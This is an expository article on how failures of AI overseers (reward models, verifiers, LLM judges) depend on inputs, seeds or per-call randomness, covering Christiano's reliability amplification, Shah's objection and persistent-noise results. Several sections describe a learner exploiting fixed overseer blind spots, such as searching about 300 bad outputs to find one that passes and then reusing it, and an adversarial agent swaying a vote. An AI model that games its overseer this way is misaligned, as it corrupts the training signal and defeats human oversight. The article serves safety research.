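# Input-dependent and independent failure probabilities in models of AI overseers

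## What it means for an overseer to fail with small probability

An overseer is whatever judges the outputs of an AI system. It may be a person, a program that compares answers with a key, a reward model (a neural network trained to predict human ratings) or another language model. The system it judges is the learner, and each judgement is a verdict. Developers train on these verdicts, so each one can affect more than the output it judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes the common arrangement in which a language model decides which of two responses is better and that decision becomes the training signal for another model.

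Theorems about oversight and accounts of training experiments often assume that the overseer fails "with small probability", say 1%. This is incomplete because it doesn't specify the source of randomness, which could be the choice of output to be judged, how the overseer's training happened to turn out, or what happens inside the overseer on a particular call. Two overseers that are each wrong 1% of the time can therefore behave very differently when someone repeats a question.

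### Inputs, seeds and coins

Write x for the input, meaning everything the overseer sees: a maths problem together with the learner's solution, for instance. Write s for the seed, the random choices made once, in training or at set-up, and kept from then on. Write c for the coins, the randomness that is new on every call, such as the random sampling by which a language model picks its next word. The error is then a function of all three:

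e(x, s, c) = 1 if the verdict is wrong, and 0 if it is right.

The input, the seed and the coin flips together determine whether the overseer fails. So "the overseer fails with probability 1%" has a definite meaning only once we know which of the three are random and which are fixed.

The failure rate at an input, θ(x), is the probability over the coins that the verdict on x is wrong, for a given seed. The average failure rate, ε = E[θ(x)], is the mean of θ(x) over inputs drawn from a stated question distribution μ. An error is called fresh if it depends on the coins and fixed if it recurs whenever the same input comes back.

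The function θ comes from software engineering. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked how much reliability a critical system gains when several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. Of all the programs that might have been written, their θ(x) was the share that fail on input x. The algebra carries over unchanged, but because each program is deterministic, their θ averages over the choice of program, which corresponds to the seed here and not to the coins.

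Now take a million possible inputs, all equally likely under μ, and three overseers.

The coin overseer errs with a fresh 1% chance on every call, whatever the input. Its θ(x) is 0.01 everywhere.

The rule overseer is always wrong on the same 10,000 inputs and always right on the other 990,000. It might be a program that rejects correct answers written in some unusual format. Its θ(x) is 1 on those 10,000 inputs and 0 on the rest.

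The seed overseer picks its 10,000 bad inputs at random during set-up and keeps them. Its θ(x) is also 1 or 0, but nobody could have known beforehand which value each input would get.

All three have ε = 1%. After set-up, the seed overseer behaves in the same way as the rule overseer, but before the seed is chosen, each particular input has a 1% chance of ending up bad. The statement "for every input, the overseer errs with probability 1%" is therefore true of both the coin overseer, with the probability taken over coin flips, and the seed overseer, with the probability taken over seeds. A theorem that assumes one of these two overseers may well fail for the other.

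The rule overseer's 1% failure rate depends on μ. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) makes this point about ordinary software, noting that a program is either right or wrong on a given input, and its errors look random only because the inputs arrive at random. If half of all inputs came from the 10,000 bad ones, the rule overseer's ε would be 50%, whereas the coin overseer's is 1% under any distribution. The seed overseer's expected error is 1% if the distribution is fixed before the seed is drawn, but can be higher if it is fixed afterwards. This is how a learner trained on the seed overseer's verdicts can come to exploit its mistakes.

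### Asking three times

An obvious remedy for an unreliable overseer is to ask it three times and take the majority verdict. With the coin overseer, exactly two of the three calls are wrong with probability 3ε²(1 − ε), and all three are wrong with probability ε³. The sum is

3ε² − 2ε³,

which for ε = 0.01 is 0.000298, or about 0.03%. Two extra calls have cut the error rate by a factor of more than thirty.

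Taking the majority of three calls does not reduce the rule overseer's error rate. Whether its verdict is right depends only on the input, so the three verdicts are either all right or all wrong, and the majority is wrong on 1% of inputs, just as a single call is. The same holds for the seed overseer, whatever its seed, provided all three calls go to the same overseer with the same seed.

Butler and Finelli show how much assuming independence can change a failure estimate. They consider a system that runs three versions of a control program once a second, with each version failing once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, the calculated chance of a system failure within an hour is about 10⁻⁸. They call this calculation meaningless without independence, because the true chance could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

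When θ(x) takes values between 0 and 1, the formula applies at each input separately. The majority fails on x with probability 3θ(x)² − 2θ(x)³, and its overall failure rate is the mean of that expression under μ, a special case of Eckhardt and Lee's first theorem. Voting reduces failures at inputs where θ(x) is below one half but increases them where it is above one half, so a 60% chance of error becomes 64.8%. Something similar happens with real verifiers. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), a test of language models that check mathematical solutions step by step, found that majority voting cut one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores on perturbed problems from 76% to 32%. It attributes this to voting making a model that consistently applies a wrong heuristic even more consistent in its mistake.

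### Three properties called independence

The arithmetic for the coin overseer used two separate facts. Writers tend to call both of them "independence", and they also use that word for a third fact that the arithmetic did not need.

One property is independence between repeated calls on the same input, which means that for a fixed x, an error on one call doesn't change the probability of an error on the next. The coin overseer has this property. The seed overseer lacks it if we calculate probabilities before the seed is chosen, because two calls on x are then both wrong with probability 1%, not 0.01%. Once the seed is chosen, the property holds trivially, because the verdict on x is certain. The rule overseer also has it only trivially.

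Independence between errors on different inputs is a separate property, which the seed overseer very nearly has. Learning that one input is bad lowers the chance that another is bad only from 10,000 in a million to 9,999 in 999,999. So errors can be independent across inputs and still repeat every time the overseer sees the same input. The reverse is also possible. Suppose a human grader is careless on one day in a hundred and gets everything wrong that day. If the grader judges the same input on three different days, the majority verdict is wrong 0.03% of the time. But if the grader marks 10,000 solutions in one day, they make either no errors or 10,000, while the coin overseer would make about 100, give or take ten.

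Constancy is a further condition, which requires θ(x) to be the same at every input. An overseer can satisfy both kinds of independence without it, for example by failing independently on each call with probability 20% on hard inputs and zero on easy ones. Without constancy, one cannot put the average ε into the voting formula.

Eckhardt and Lee use a pair of coins to show why it matters whether θ is constant. Each coin shows tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and each condition holds half the time, so each coin shows tails half the time overall. The two tosses are independent within either condition. But the probability that both show tails is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, whereas multiplying the averages would give 0.25. Their second theorem gives the general result that failures on a randomly chosen input are independent if and only if θ is constant,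 except on a set of inputs with probability zero. They also say that anyone who uses the independence formula is assuming a constant θ, knowingly or not, and that this assumption is probably unreasonable in most applications.

Littlewood and Rushby (2011) explain in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that a failure by one component is evidence that the input was hard, which makes a failure by the other more likely. Two components that each fail once in a thousand demands will therefore generally fail together more often than once in a million.

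### Between the extremes

How much more often depends on how widely θ varies. Fix an input x and call the overseer twice with separate coins. Both verdicts are wrong with probability θ(x)². Now let x come from μ and take the mean:

E[θ²] = ε² + Var(θ).

This identity rearranges the definition of variance. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, derive it for pairs of programs and show that if one call has failed, the other fails with probability ε + Var(θ)/ε. A verdict that is certain is independent of its repetition, so the identity also covers the rule overseer and the seed overseer.

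It also covers errors that cluster on similar inputs. Suppose a cluster overseer errs only on answers containing square roots, which make up 5% of its inputs. Each time it judges such an answer, it has an independent 20% chance of erring, so its ε is again 1%.

| Overseer (ε = 1% for all) | θ(x) | Two calls both wrong | Second wrong, given the first was | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
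| Coin | 1% everywhere | 0.01% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Cluster | 20% on 5% of inputs | 0.2% | 20% | 0.52% |
| Rule, or seed once settled | 100% on 1% of inputs | 1% | 100% | 1% |

Voting roughly halves the cluster overseer's error rate, a much smaller improvement than the coin overseer gets. The cluster overseer has a 0.2% chance of erring both times when it judges the same input twice. If θ is constant within each family, the chance is the same when it judges two different inputs from one family, picked at random in proportion to its size. Similar inputs then behave partly like repetitions of one input.

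Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this kind of clustering in rule-based programs that check mathematical answers. A small language model wrote eight answers to each of 24,998 problems. The verifier's errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The clustering was strong for symbolic expressions and roots, and absent for answers with a unit attached. Xin notes that the correlation figure pools problems of different difficulty. Pooling would produce a positive correlation even if errors were independent given the problem, for the reason the identity gives.

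The corresponding correlation between repeated calls on one input is Var(θ)/(ε(1 − ε)). It is 0 for the coin overseer, about 0.19 for the cluster overseer and 1 for the rule overseer. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) uses this quantity for AI verifiers that sometimes accept wrong answers, and shows that two verdicts per input are enough to estimate it. With only one verdict per input, one can estimate ε but not the correlation, however many inputs one tries.

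Human judges fall between the extremes as well. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners on image pairs they had judged some seven months before. In the first round these examiners had wrongly ruled out a match on 8.8% of the matching pairs they compared. If every such error were a fresh coin with a constant rate, they should have repeated roughly that share of their errors; if every error were fixed, all of them. They repeated 30%. (None of the four false matches recurred, but four is too few to say much.)

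Most of the evidence on language models as judges concerns consistency, which is easier to measure than correctness but can mislead. For right-or-wrong verdicts, two calls disagree with probability 2E[θ(1 − θ)], so an input that the judge always gets wrong, with θ(x) = 1, adds nothing to the disagreement rate. Repeated calls do show that randomness between calls matters far more on some inputs than on others. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two older OpenAI models 29 comparisons 50 times each, shuffling the order of the answers. GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on eight of them, and on another eight it departed from its own majority verdict more than a fifth of the time. Setting the sampling temperature to zero is meant to remove the randomness in word choice, but verdicts still vary between calls. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran GPT-4.1 at that setting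 on about 500 fixed pairs of answers. The average score moved by about one point, while 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed, mostly where the judge had only a weak preference.

A stable verdict can still be wrong. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 essays three times each. Variation between calls made up 7.8% of the total variance, differences in overall severity between judges 16.7%, and judges' particular reactions to particular essays 14.3%. Averaging repeated calls to one judge reduces only the variation between calls. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested models on answering finance questions rather than judging, and found that 60% of wrong answers were highly consistent under rewording and similar changes. Of these consistent wrong answers, 77.7% were identical in every variant.

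No finite number of calls can prove that an overseer will always err on a given input. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts a model's error as "self-consistent" when 15 random samples all repeat it. This is a sensible working definition, but an input with θ(x) = 0.95 would still produce 15 wrong verdicts in a row nearly half the time. Repeated calls also cannot distinguish a rule overseer from a seed overseer. That requires drawing a new seed and checking which errors remain. Hossain and colleagues did this with two judges fine-tuned from the same model and differing only in training seed. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, so a good part of their errors did not depend on the seed.

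## Voting among copies of an agent: Christiano's reliability amplification

Reliability amplification is a way to make an AI agent fail less often by having several copies of it deliberate and vote. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, proposed it in October 2016, along with an explicit model of how the agents fail. A later objection to the proposal concerns whether failures depend on the input.

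Voting was one part of a larger plan for building strong AI out of weak agents that people can trust. In a step Christiano calls capability amplification, many copies of a weak agent each handle a small piece of a problem, and together they produce a better answer than any one of them could. Developers then train a faster agent to imitate the group or to earn its approval, and repeat the process with the new agent. When the new agent trains on approval, it is the learner and the group is its overseer.

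However, every extra call adds another chance of failure. Suppose each call fails with probability 1%, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the result. Ten calls then fail with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A new agent that copies the group exactly has this same failure rate, and a group of ten such agents fails 63% of the time. Starting from a much smaller rate only delays the problem. If each call initially fails with probability one in a million, the failure probability still passes 60% after six rounds of grouping and copying.

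### The failure model

Christiano treats the weak agent as a random draw from a distribution over policies, where a policy is a rule for how to act in every situation. With probability 1 − ε, the draw is an aligned policy, which tries to do what its users want. With probability ε, it is an adversarial policy, which may do anything. Formally, he requires the distribution to be within total variation distance ε of a benign one, meaning that the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event differ by at most ε.

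This requirement is strong because it applies to each input separately. For any input x, "the agent behaves badly on x" is one such event, so if benign policies never behave badly on x, the agent does so with probability at most ε. In the notation of the previous section, θ(x) ≤ ε for all x, with the probability taken over the draw of the agent. An agent whose average failure rate is ε need not satisfy this, since it might always fail on a few inputs.

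The model also does not specify how often an agent is drawn. If ε is the chance that a training run produces an adversarial agent, then three copies of one trained agent are either all aligned or all adversarial, and voting among them does not reduce the chance of failure. Failures also no longer compound across calls. With ε = 1%, ten calls to the same agent fail with probability 1%, not 9.6%. Both the problem Christiano describes and his remedy therefore require separate draws.

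### Three agents and a vote

For a single decision, the remedy is to sample three agents from the distribution and let them talk for a while. Each agent proposes an action. They then hold an approval vote, in which each agent may endorse as many of the three proposals as it likes. The group takes the proposal with the most approvals and breaks ties at random.

If all three agents are aligned, the group acts well. If two or three are adversarial, assume that it acts badly. By the majority formula this happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. The interesting case is a group with exactly one adversarial agent, which has probability 3ε(1 − ε)². Let q be the chance that such a group adopts the adversarial proposal. The total probability of failure is then

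3ε(1 − ε)²q + 3ε² − 2ε³.

Choosing among the proposals at random would make q one third and the total about ε, so voting would not help. If the two aligned agents always recognise the bad proposal, q is zero and only the terms in ε² and ε³ remain. Christiano describes this best case as a reduction from ε to O(ε²), meaning at most a constant times ε² when ε is small. For ε = 1%, the total is 0.03%.

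Christiano expects real agents to do less well. With q = 0.1, the failure probability falls by a constant factor of roughly three, from 1% to 0.32%. Reducing it further requires repeating the procedure, with each of the three agents replaced by a group of three. Any advantage over random choice helps, as long as the aligned agents keep that advantage from one round to the next.

The vote also has to recover more reliability than capability amplification loses. In the best case, copies of the agent fail independently. If there are again ten calls, but a majority vote of three copies now decides each one, an initial failure probability of 1% falls to 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after two. An initial 5% rises to 7% after one round. The break-even point is a little above 3%, so the scheme only works for agents that are already fairly reliable.

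Voting has another cost, because agents that spend time arguing and criticising have less time to think about the problem. Suppose a round of voting divides the failure probability by R but lowers capability by Δ, while a round of capability amplification multiplies the failure probability by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. Christiano's condition for progress on both fronts is

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

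The capability gained by giving up a unit of reliability must exceed the capability lost in restoring that unit, with reliability measured on a logarithmic scale. Christiano thought it plausible, but not certain, that some procedure meets this condition.

### Agreement and balance

Majority voting in ordinary computing relies on every working copy producing the same correct answer, but an agent choosing an action may have many acceptable options. Christiano's example is an agent that picks at random among 100 answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. Three such agents will give three different answers 97% of the time. If they cannot recognise one another's answers as good, each answer is equally likely to win, so the bad one still wins 1% of the time, however many agents vote. For voting to help, the agents must be able to reach a consensus, or at least to recognise good proposals more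 often than chance.

Sequential decisions make this harder. A good first move may be part of a plan that only the agent that proposed it fully understands. If the group adopts the move, it depends on that agent for the later steps too, and the other two can't take over if the agent turns out to be adversarial. Christiano therefore requires the agents not only to agree on each action but also to jointly develop a shared version of any private plan or notes that one of them would have used, so that the others can continue without that agent.

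The agents' abilities must also be roughly equal. If the bad draw is a malicious superintelligence and the good draws are friendly humans, it may persuade the other two. Even if its own proposal is rejected, it can do damage by backing whichever of the two honest proposals is more likely to fail in a way the humans cannot foresee. The chance that a group contains at least one bad agent is nearly 3ε, so this influence could undo the gain from voting. Aligned agents can offset it if the bad agent is no smarter than they are.

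The majority formula includes none of these conditions. It is based on the number of wrong votes and leaves out how one voter might change another's mind. A low θ(x) at every input is therefore necessary but not sufficient for Christiano's best case.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, who summarised Christiano's proposals in the AI safety digest *Alignment Newsletter*, questioned the failure model when Christiano republished the proposal in 2019. He pointed out that the scheme seems to need a small probability of failure on any given input. It makes matters worse where the agents are very likely to fail.

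Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and each agent independently gets it wrong with probability θ(x) = 0.6. By the majority formula, a majority vote among three agents is wrong with probability 0.648. Replacing each voter with a group of three raises this to 0.716, and repeating the replacement raises it to 0.803 and then 0.899. After these four rounds of voting, 81 agents together are wrong about 90% of the time, while a single agent is wrong 60% of the time.

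Suppose that one input in sixty is of this kind and the agents never fail on the others. The average failure rate is 1%, as in the earlier examples, but the first vote raises it to 1.08% and the fourth to about 1.5%. With a constant θ of 1%, the same four votes would make failure almost impossible. A designer who knows only that ε is 1% therefore can't tell whether voting will help or hurt.

Shah saw that hard inputs might belong to a different part of Christiano's plan, and looked for a kind of failure that voting could address. Perhaps an agent could become incorrigible, meaning that it no longer accepts correction from the people in charge of it. This failure would come from the agent's motivation and would not depend on the question it was given. But Shah found it hard to see how such a failure would arise, since one would expect some particular input to trigger it. If the agents only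 saw inputs too small to do so, they should never fail, and the ε in the model would not correspond to any failure.

Training is one possible source of this randomness. A training run can go wrong in a way that affects everything the resulting agent does, and nobody can predict which run will. Failure is then all-or-nothing and independent of the input, but still probabilistic, as Christiano's mixture requires. However, the three voters would have to come from three separate training runs. Randomness in how one trained agent chooses its words would not be enough, unless that randomness itself occasionally made the agent adversarial.

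### Security amplification

Christiano had already drawn the distinction in an exchange with Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment. He explained that reliability amplification raises the probability of success on any fixed input, provided that probability is high enough at the start. He added that the agent may always fail on some inputs, and he assigned the task of shrinking that set to a separate procedure. Voting was therefore never meant to handle the case of θ(x) = 0.6.

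The separate procedure is security amplification, which aims to make bad inputs harder to find. Christiano prefers to measure the difficulty of finding a bad input rather than the share of inputs that are bad, because an input that nobody can find does no harm in practice. Each round should multiply the difficulty, so a few rounds make it very large. His suggested method, meta-execution, splits an input into small parts and gives them to separate copies of the agent, none of which sees the whole. A phrase that would make the agent fail might then never reach any copy intact. He later added that meta-execution cannot work on its own. Shah called security amplification the counterpoint to reliability amplification and said that his earlier confusion still applied. He also described a further option, in which the agent writes many versions of a subquestion and picks one at random.

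Choosing wording at random can prevent copies of an agent from all failing together. Suppose an agent always fails on one of ten possible wordings and never on the other nine. If it always uses the bad wording, θ(x) = 1 and voting does not help. If each of three agents independently picks its wording at random, θ(x) falls to 0.1 and the majority fails with probability 2.8%. In Christiano's intended division of labour, security amplification only has to stop an attacker from causing failure with high probability, and voting can then reduce the remaining failure probability.

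Rephrasing works only if the wording causes the failure. Christiano's example of a harder case is an argument that persuades people when it shouldn't, which would still persuade them however it was phrased. Such failures may be common, since many of the wrong answers in Zhang and colleagues' finance test persisted after rewording.

### Does a 1% failure change the reward by 0.01?

Christiano also suggested that reinforcement learning has some reliability amplification built in. In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and comes to favour the actions that earn the most. If the reward is the overseer's approval and the overseer fails with probability 1%, he argued, the failures change the reward function by only 0.01, so the learner should still avoid highly undesirable actions.

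To test the claim, suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a good action is worth 0.9, and a bad action is worth 0. An overseer that fails may return any reward in that range, so at worst it gives the good action 0 and the bad action 1.

The claim is correct if errors occur independently on each trial, with probability 1% for every action. Over many trials, the good action earns at least 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 on average, and the bad action earns at most 0.01. The bad action will sometimes receive a reward of 1 by luck, but it will lose that advantage when the learner tries it again.

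If the errors are fixed, the claim can fail completely. Suppose the overseer is always wrong on 1% of actions, including the bad action, and always right on the rest. The bad action then earns a reward of 1 on every trial, while the good action earns 0.9. A learner that maximises reward will choose the bad action, and more trials will only reinforce that choice. The average change in reward across all actions is still at most 0.01, but the change for the bad action is 1.

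| Overseer's errors | Good action earns | Bad action earns | Learner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, 1% at every action | at least 0.891 | at most 0.01 | good |
| Fresh, 40% at every action | at least 0.54 | at most 0.40 | good |
| Fixed, on 1% of actions including the bad one | 0.9 | 1 | bad |

An overseer that is wrong 40% of the time at every action still steers the learner away from the bad action, but one that is wrong on 1% of actions may not. In this example, any limit on θ below about 47% would be enough, as long as it holds at both actions.

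The same arithmetic gives the general condition. Let r(a) be the true worth of action a, and suppose that θ(a) ≤ δ for every action. The best action then earns at least (1 − δ) times its worth, and any other action a earns at most (1 − δ)r(a) + δ. A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward therefore loses at most δ/(1 − δ) compared with the best choice. For δ = 1% this is 0.0101, almost exactly Christiano's figure. The derivation uses the bound at the best action and at the action the learner chooses. Since nobody knows in advance which action the learner will choose, the bound must hold for every action, and a bound on the average of θ is not enough.

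An average failure rate ε can still be informative if the learner stays close to the distribution on which ε was measured. If the learner picks no action more than K times as often as that distribution does, the average failure rate on its actions is at most Kε. With ε = 1% and K = 10, that is 10%. But if the learner settles on one of a million equally likely actions, K is a million and the bound is far above 100%, so it is uninformative. A learner can also find a blind spot without an elaborate search. If 1% of actions are always misjudged, a learner that tries 100 actions at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one misjudged action, and a learner that tries 500 has a 99% chance.

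Christiano's remark is consistent with his failure model, provided each judgement comes from a new draw of the overseer. The model then guarantees θ(a) ≤ ε at every action, which is the condition just derived. The guarantee does not hold if developers draw one overseer and train against it throughout. When he set out security amplification, Christiano also warned that optimising hard for human approval would probably lead to the inputs on which human judgement is unreasonable. This can happen even if the learner does not intend to deceive, because training strengthens whatever earned a high reward, including an action that the overseer misjudges every time.

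## Overseers whose random errors are drawn once and then kept

Christiano's failure model requires a new draw of the overseer for every judgement, but developers usually train one reward model, or write one checking program, and use it for a whole training run. If a reward model's errors depend on how its own training happened to turn out, they are random until that training ends and fixed afterwards. The seed overseer is the simplest case. Learning theorists call such errors persistent noise and have worked out how much a learner can still achieve despite them.

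### A random choice among deterministic overseers

The verdict on input x under seed s is V(x, s). The learner submits inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and may choose each one using all earlier verdicts and its own randomness, w. The developers draw s independently of w.

Now fix both s and w, and let f(x) = V(x, s). This f is an ordinary function with nothing random left in it. The learner's choice of x₁ depends only on w, so it is the same whether the learner faces the seeded overseer or a deterministic overseer that computes f. Both return f(x₁). The learner has then seen the same thing in both cases, so it makes the same choice of x₂, and so on to the end of training. Since the two histories agree for every s and w, they also have the same distribution:

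P(history h) = Σₛ P(s) · P(history h | the overseer is V(·, s)).

The right-hand side describes a developer who picks one deterministic overseer at random from a collection before training starts. The learner cannot tell from the verdicts which of the two descriptions is true. *Learning Fallible Deterministic Finite Automata*, a paper on learning simple string-reading machines from an unreliable expert, uses the same idea by treating an expert with persistent errors as a truth table with some corrupted entries.

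The argument requires an overseer that uses no new randomness when judging and whose verdicts do not depend on what it judged before. If the overseer does use new randomness, the seed fixes the failure rate θ(x) at every input but not the individual verdicts.

When errors at different inputs are independent, the overseer can toss a coin for each input when the learner first submits it, then record the result and reuse it. The learner cannot distinguish this from settling every input at set-up. The procedure differs from the coin overseer only when the learner repeats an input, so a learner that never does so cannot tell persistent errors of this kind from fresh ones.

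### What an average over seeds leaves open

Suppose a theorem guarantees that for every input x, the verdict on x is wrong with probability at most 1% over the choice of seed. This limits how many overseers in the collection fail on x, but not how many inputs the chosen overseer fails on. The guarantee holds if every overseer is wrong on its own random 1% of inputs, and also if 99 overseers in 100 are perfect and the other one is wrong about everything.

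The guarantee gives some protection before the seed is drawn. For inputs from a fixed distribution, at most one in ten possible overseers can have an average failure rate of 10% or more, since otherwise the mean over seeds would exceed 1%. Once the seed is drawn, the developer has one particular overseer, and the mean over seeds no longer bounds its errors.

Computer scientists have studied this problem in Bloom filters, compact summaries of a set such as a white list of email addresses. A Bloom filter returns "yes" for every member of the set and, with small probability, for a non-member too. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) points out that the filter is usually set up using random choices but looks up inputs deterministically, and that the standard error bound applies to a single input that does not depend on those choices. The bound therefore does not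 hold against a spammer who sends messages to their own account to find out which sender addresses get through.

Naor and Yogev therefore ask for a guarantee that holds even when an adversary chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. They prove that a filter can achieve this against computationally limited adversaries, while still saving memory, if and only if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography assumes they exist. Their construction scrambles every input with a secret key, so earlier answers do not help the adversary predict a new false positive. However, their definition counts only false positives that the adversary has not already queried, so it does not cover an adversary who keeps reusing one mistake.

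*Bloom Filters, Adaptivity, and the Dictionary Problem* (Bender, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2017) is about repeated queries, and its point applies directly to overseers. If a wrong output has a 1% chance, over the seed, of being accepted, and a learner submits it 1,000 times, the expected number of acceptances is ten whether errors are fresh or persistent. With fresh errors, the actual number will be about ten, give or take three. With persistent errors, it is zero with probability 99% and 1,000 with probability 1%.

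Bender and colleagues also designed a filter that changes itself after each false positive, so that every later query still fails with probability at most ε, whatever the earlier answers were. This requires detecting the false positives. In a database, that requires no extra work, because a false "yes" already triggers a search of the full records, which exposes the error. An AI overseer usually has no full records to check, and if it did, developers could train on those instead.

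### Three hundred tries

A learner can search for a bad output that the overseer accepts. Suppose it submits a series of different bad outputs, and the overseer accepts each with probability 1% over the seed, independently of the others. The chance that the overseer rejects all of the first 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the learner has about a 95% chance of finding one that the overseer accepts within 300 tries. It has an even chance of finding one within 69 tries.

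The coin overseer gives the same figures because the outputs are all different. The results differ when the learner resubmits the bad output that was accepted. That output passes every time if errors are persistent, but 1% of the time if they are fresh.

Suppose the learner keeps trying new bad outputs until one passes and then submits only that one. On average, the coin overseer accepts 100 of 10,000 submissions, while the overseer with persistent errors accepts 9,901, or about 99%. An audit of the second overseer on randomly chosen bad outputs would still correctly find an error rate of 1%.

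A lower error rate delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it. With an error rate of one in ten thousand, the learner needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of success. Xin's experiment already involved about 200,000 answers.

### Sorting with comparisons that can be repeated

Sorting is a good problem for measuring how much persistent errors hinder a learner, because theorists have precise results for both persistent and non-persistent errors. The overseer compares two items, such as two essays, and reports which is better, and the learner has to put all the items in order.

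*Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) studies fresh errors, which are independent even when the learner compares the same pair again. Each comparison is right with probability at least p, a constant between one half and one. The paper proves that sorting N items into their exact order, with failure probability at most Q, takes on the order of N log(N/Q) comparisons. Some algorithm achieves this, and none can do better by more than a constant factor.

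A simple method that comes close is to run an ordinary sorting algorithm but replace each comparison with a majority vote over repetitions. With a 10% error rate, the majority of 21 repetitions is wrong about 1.4 times in a million. An ordinary algorithm can sort 1,000 items with fewer than 10,000 comparisons, so the chance that any majority is wrong is below 1.4%.

This method needs on the order of N log² N comparisons for a long list. Feige and colleagues save a factor of log N by letting the algorithm backtrack. It inserts items one at a time by binary search. Before each halving, it checks again that the item belongs in the current interval, and returns to the previous, wider interval if the check fails. Each step goes in the right direction with probability at least two thirds, so the algorithm soon corrects early mistakes. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gave sharper bounds,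 which approach the N log N of error-free sorting as the error rate goes to zero.

### Sorting with comparisons that never change

*Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) instead assumes that asking about the same pair again returns the same answer. That answer is right with probability at least ½ + γ for some constant γ > 0, and errors on different pairs are still independent. One of the paper's examples is a football league in which each pair of teams plays once.

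Nobody can recover the exact order of a long list in this model. If two items are neighbours in the true order, any third item is either above both or below both, so comparing it with them does not help to decide which of the two is higher. The only direct evidence is the single answer about that pair, which may be wrong. With 1,000 items and a 10% error rate, about 100 of the 999 neighbouring pairs have a permanently wrong answer.

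Braverman and Mossel instead look for an order that contradicts as few of the answers as possible. If all answers have the same error rate, this is the most likely order given the evidence. For n items they prove that, with high probability:

- an algorithm can find such an order in polynomial time, using a constant times n log n comparisons;
- the distances between each item's place in this order and its true place add up to at most a constant times n;
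- no single item is more than a constant times log n places away from its true place.

The average item is therefore only a constant number of places from its correct position, however long the list. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the exponent is enormous. In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) calculate from the original proof that it is roughly 110,525/(1 − 2p)⁴, where p is here the error rate, or about 270,000 at a 10% error rate. When all comparisons share an error rate below one quarter, their algorithm gives the same two guarantees on distance in time proportional to n log n. They also prove that no algorithm can improve either guarantee by more than a constant factor.

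Persistent errors therefore make the sorted result less precise, and further comparisons cannot fix this. The errors do not increase the order of magnitude of the sorting time.

Items can still be sorted approximately because errors on different pairs are independent. Braverman and Mossel place a new item in a roughly sorted list by dividing the list into blocks whose length is proportional to log n, comparing the item with every member of a block, and taking the majority. If the whole block lies below the item, each comparison is a separate question with the same right answer. At a 10% error rate, a majority over 21 different members then fails about 1.4 times in a million, the same as a majority over 21 repetitions with independent errors. The majority is unreliable only for blocks close to the item's true place, where some members are above it and some below.

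The limit of log n places has a similar explanation. At a 10% error rate, the chance that an item wrongly beats all six items just above it is one in a million. In a list of a million items, this should happen about once, and nothing in the answers then shows that the item is out of place.

A developer can also compare two learners with a seed overseer by averaging over different questions. Suppose learner A is right 80% of the time and learner B 70%, and the overseer misjudges each output independently with probability 10%. It then accepts 74% of A's outputs and 66% of B's. With 1,000 different outputs from each, that gap is about four times its standard error, so the ranking is reliable even though every wrong verdict is permanent. But this works only if the choice of outputs doesn't depend on the overseer's errors. If B has already searched for a bad output that passes, and now submits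 it 1,000 times, the overseer repeats the same wrong verdict each time. Geissmann and colleagues need a similar condition in their search step, where the order of the list must not depend on the errors in comparing its items with the new one.

### A teacher who will never know

Persistent failures can also be refusals to answer. In *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, Angluin and Slonim imagine a teacher who tosses a coin once for each possible example, with probability p of heads. If the coin lands heads, the teacher always replies "I don't know" to that example. Otherwise the teacher always answers it correctly.

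The learner has to identify a monotone DNF formula, which is a rule such as "(fever and cough) or rash". An example is positive if it has all the features in at least one of the listed combinations. The learner may ask whether a particular example is positive. It may also propose a complete rule, and the reply is always correct and includes a counterexample if the rule is wrong. Learning from proposals alone takes exponential time.

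If the teacher answers every question, the learner can start from a positive example and remove features one at a time, as long as the result stays positive, until only one of the combinations remains. A reply of "I don't know" interrupts this process, and asking again gets the same reply. Angluin and Slonim's learner therefore tries removing up to d features at once. If every complete combination is more than d removals away, at least 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 2 of the examples produced by these removals must still be positive, and the search gets stuck only if the teacher replies "I don't know" to all of them. When the teacher gives that reply for half of all examples, the probability of getting stuck in this way is at most one in four for d = 1, one in 64 for d = 2 and one in 16,384 for d = 3.

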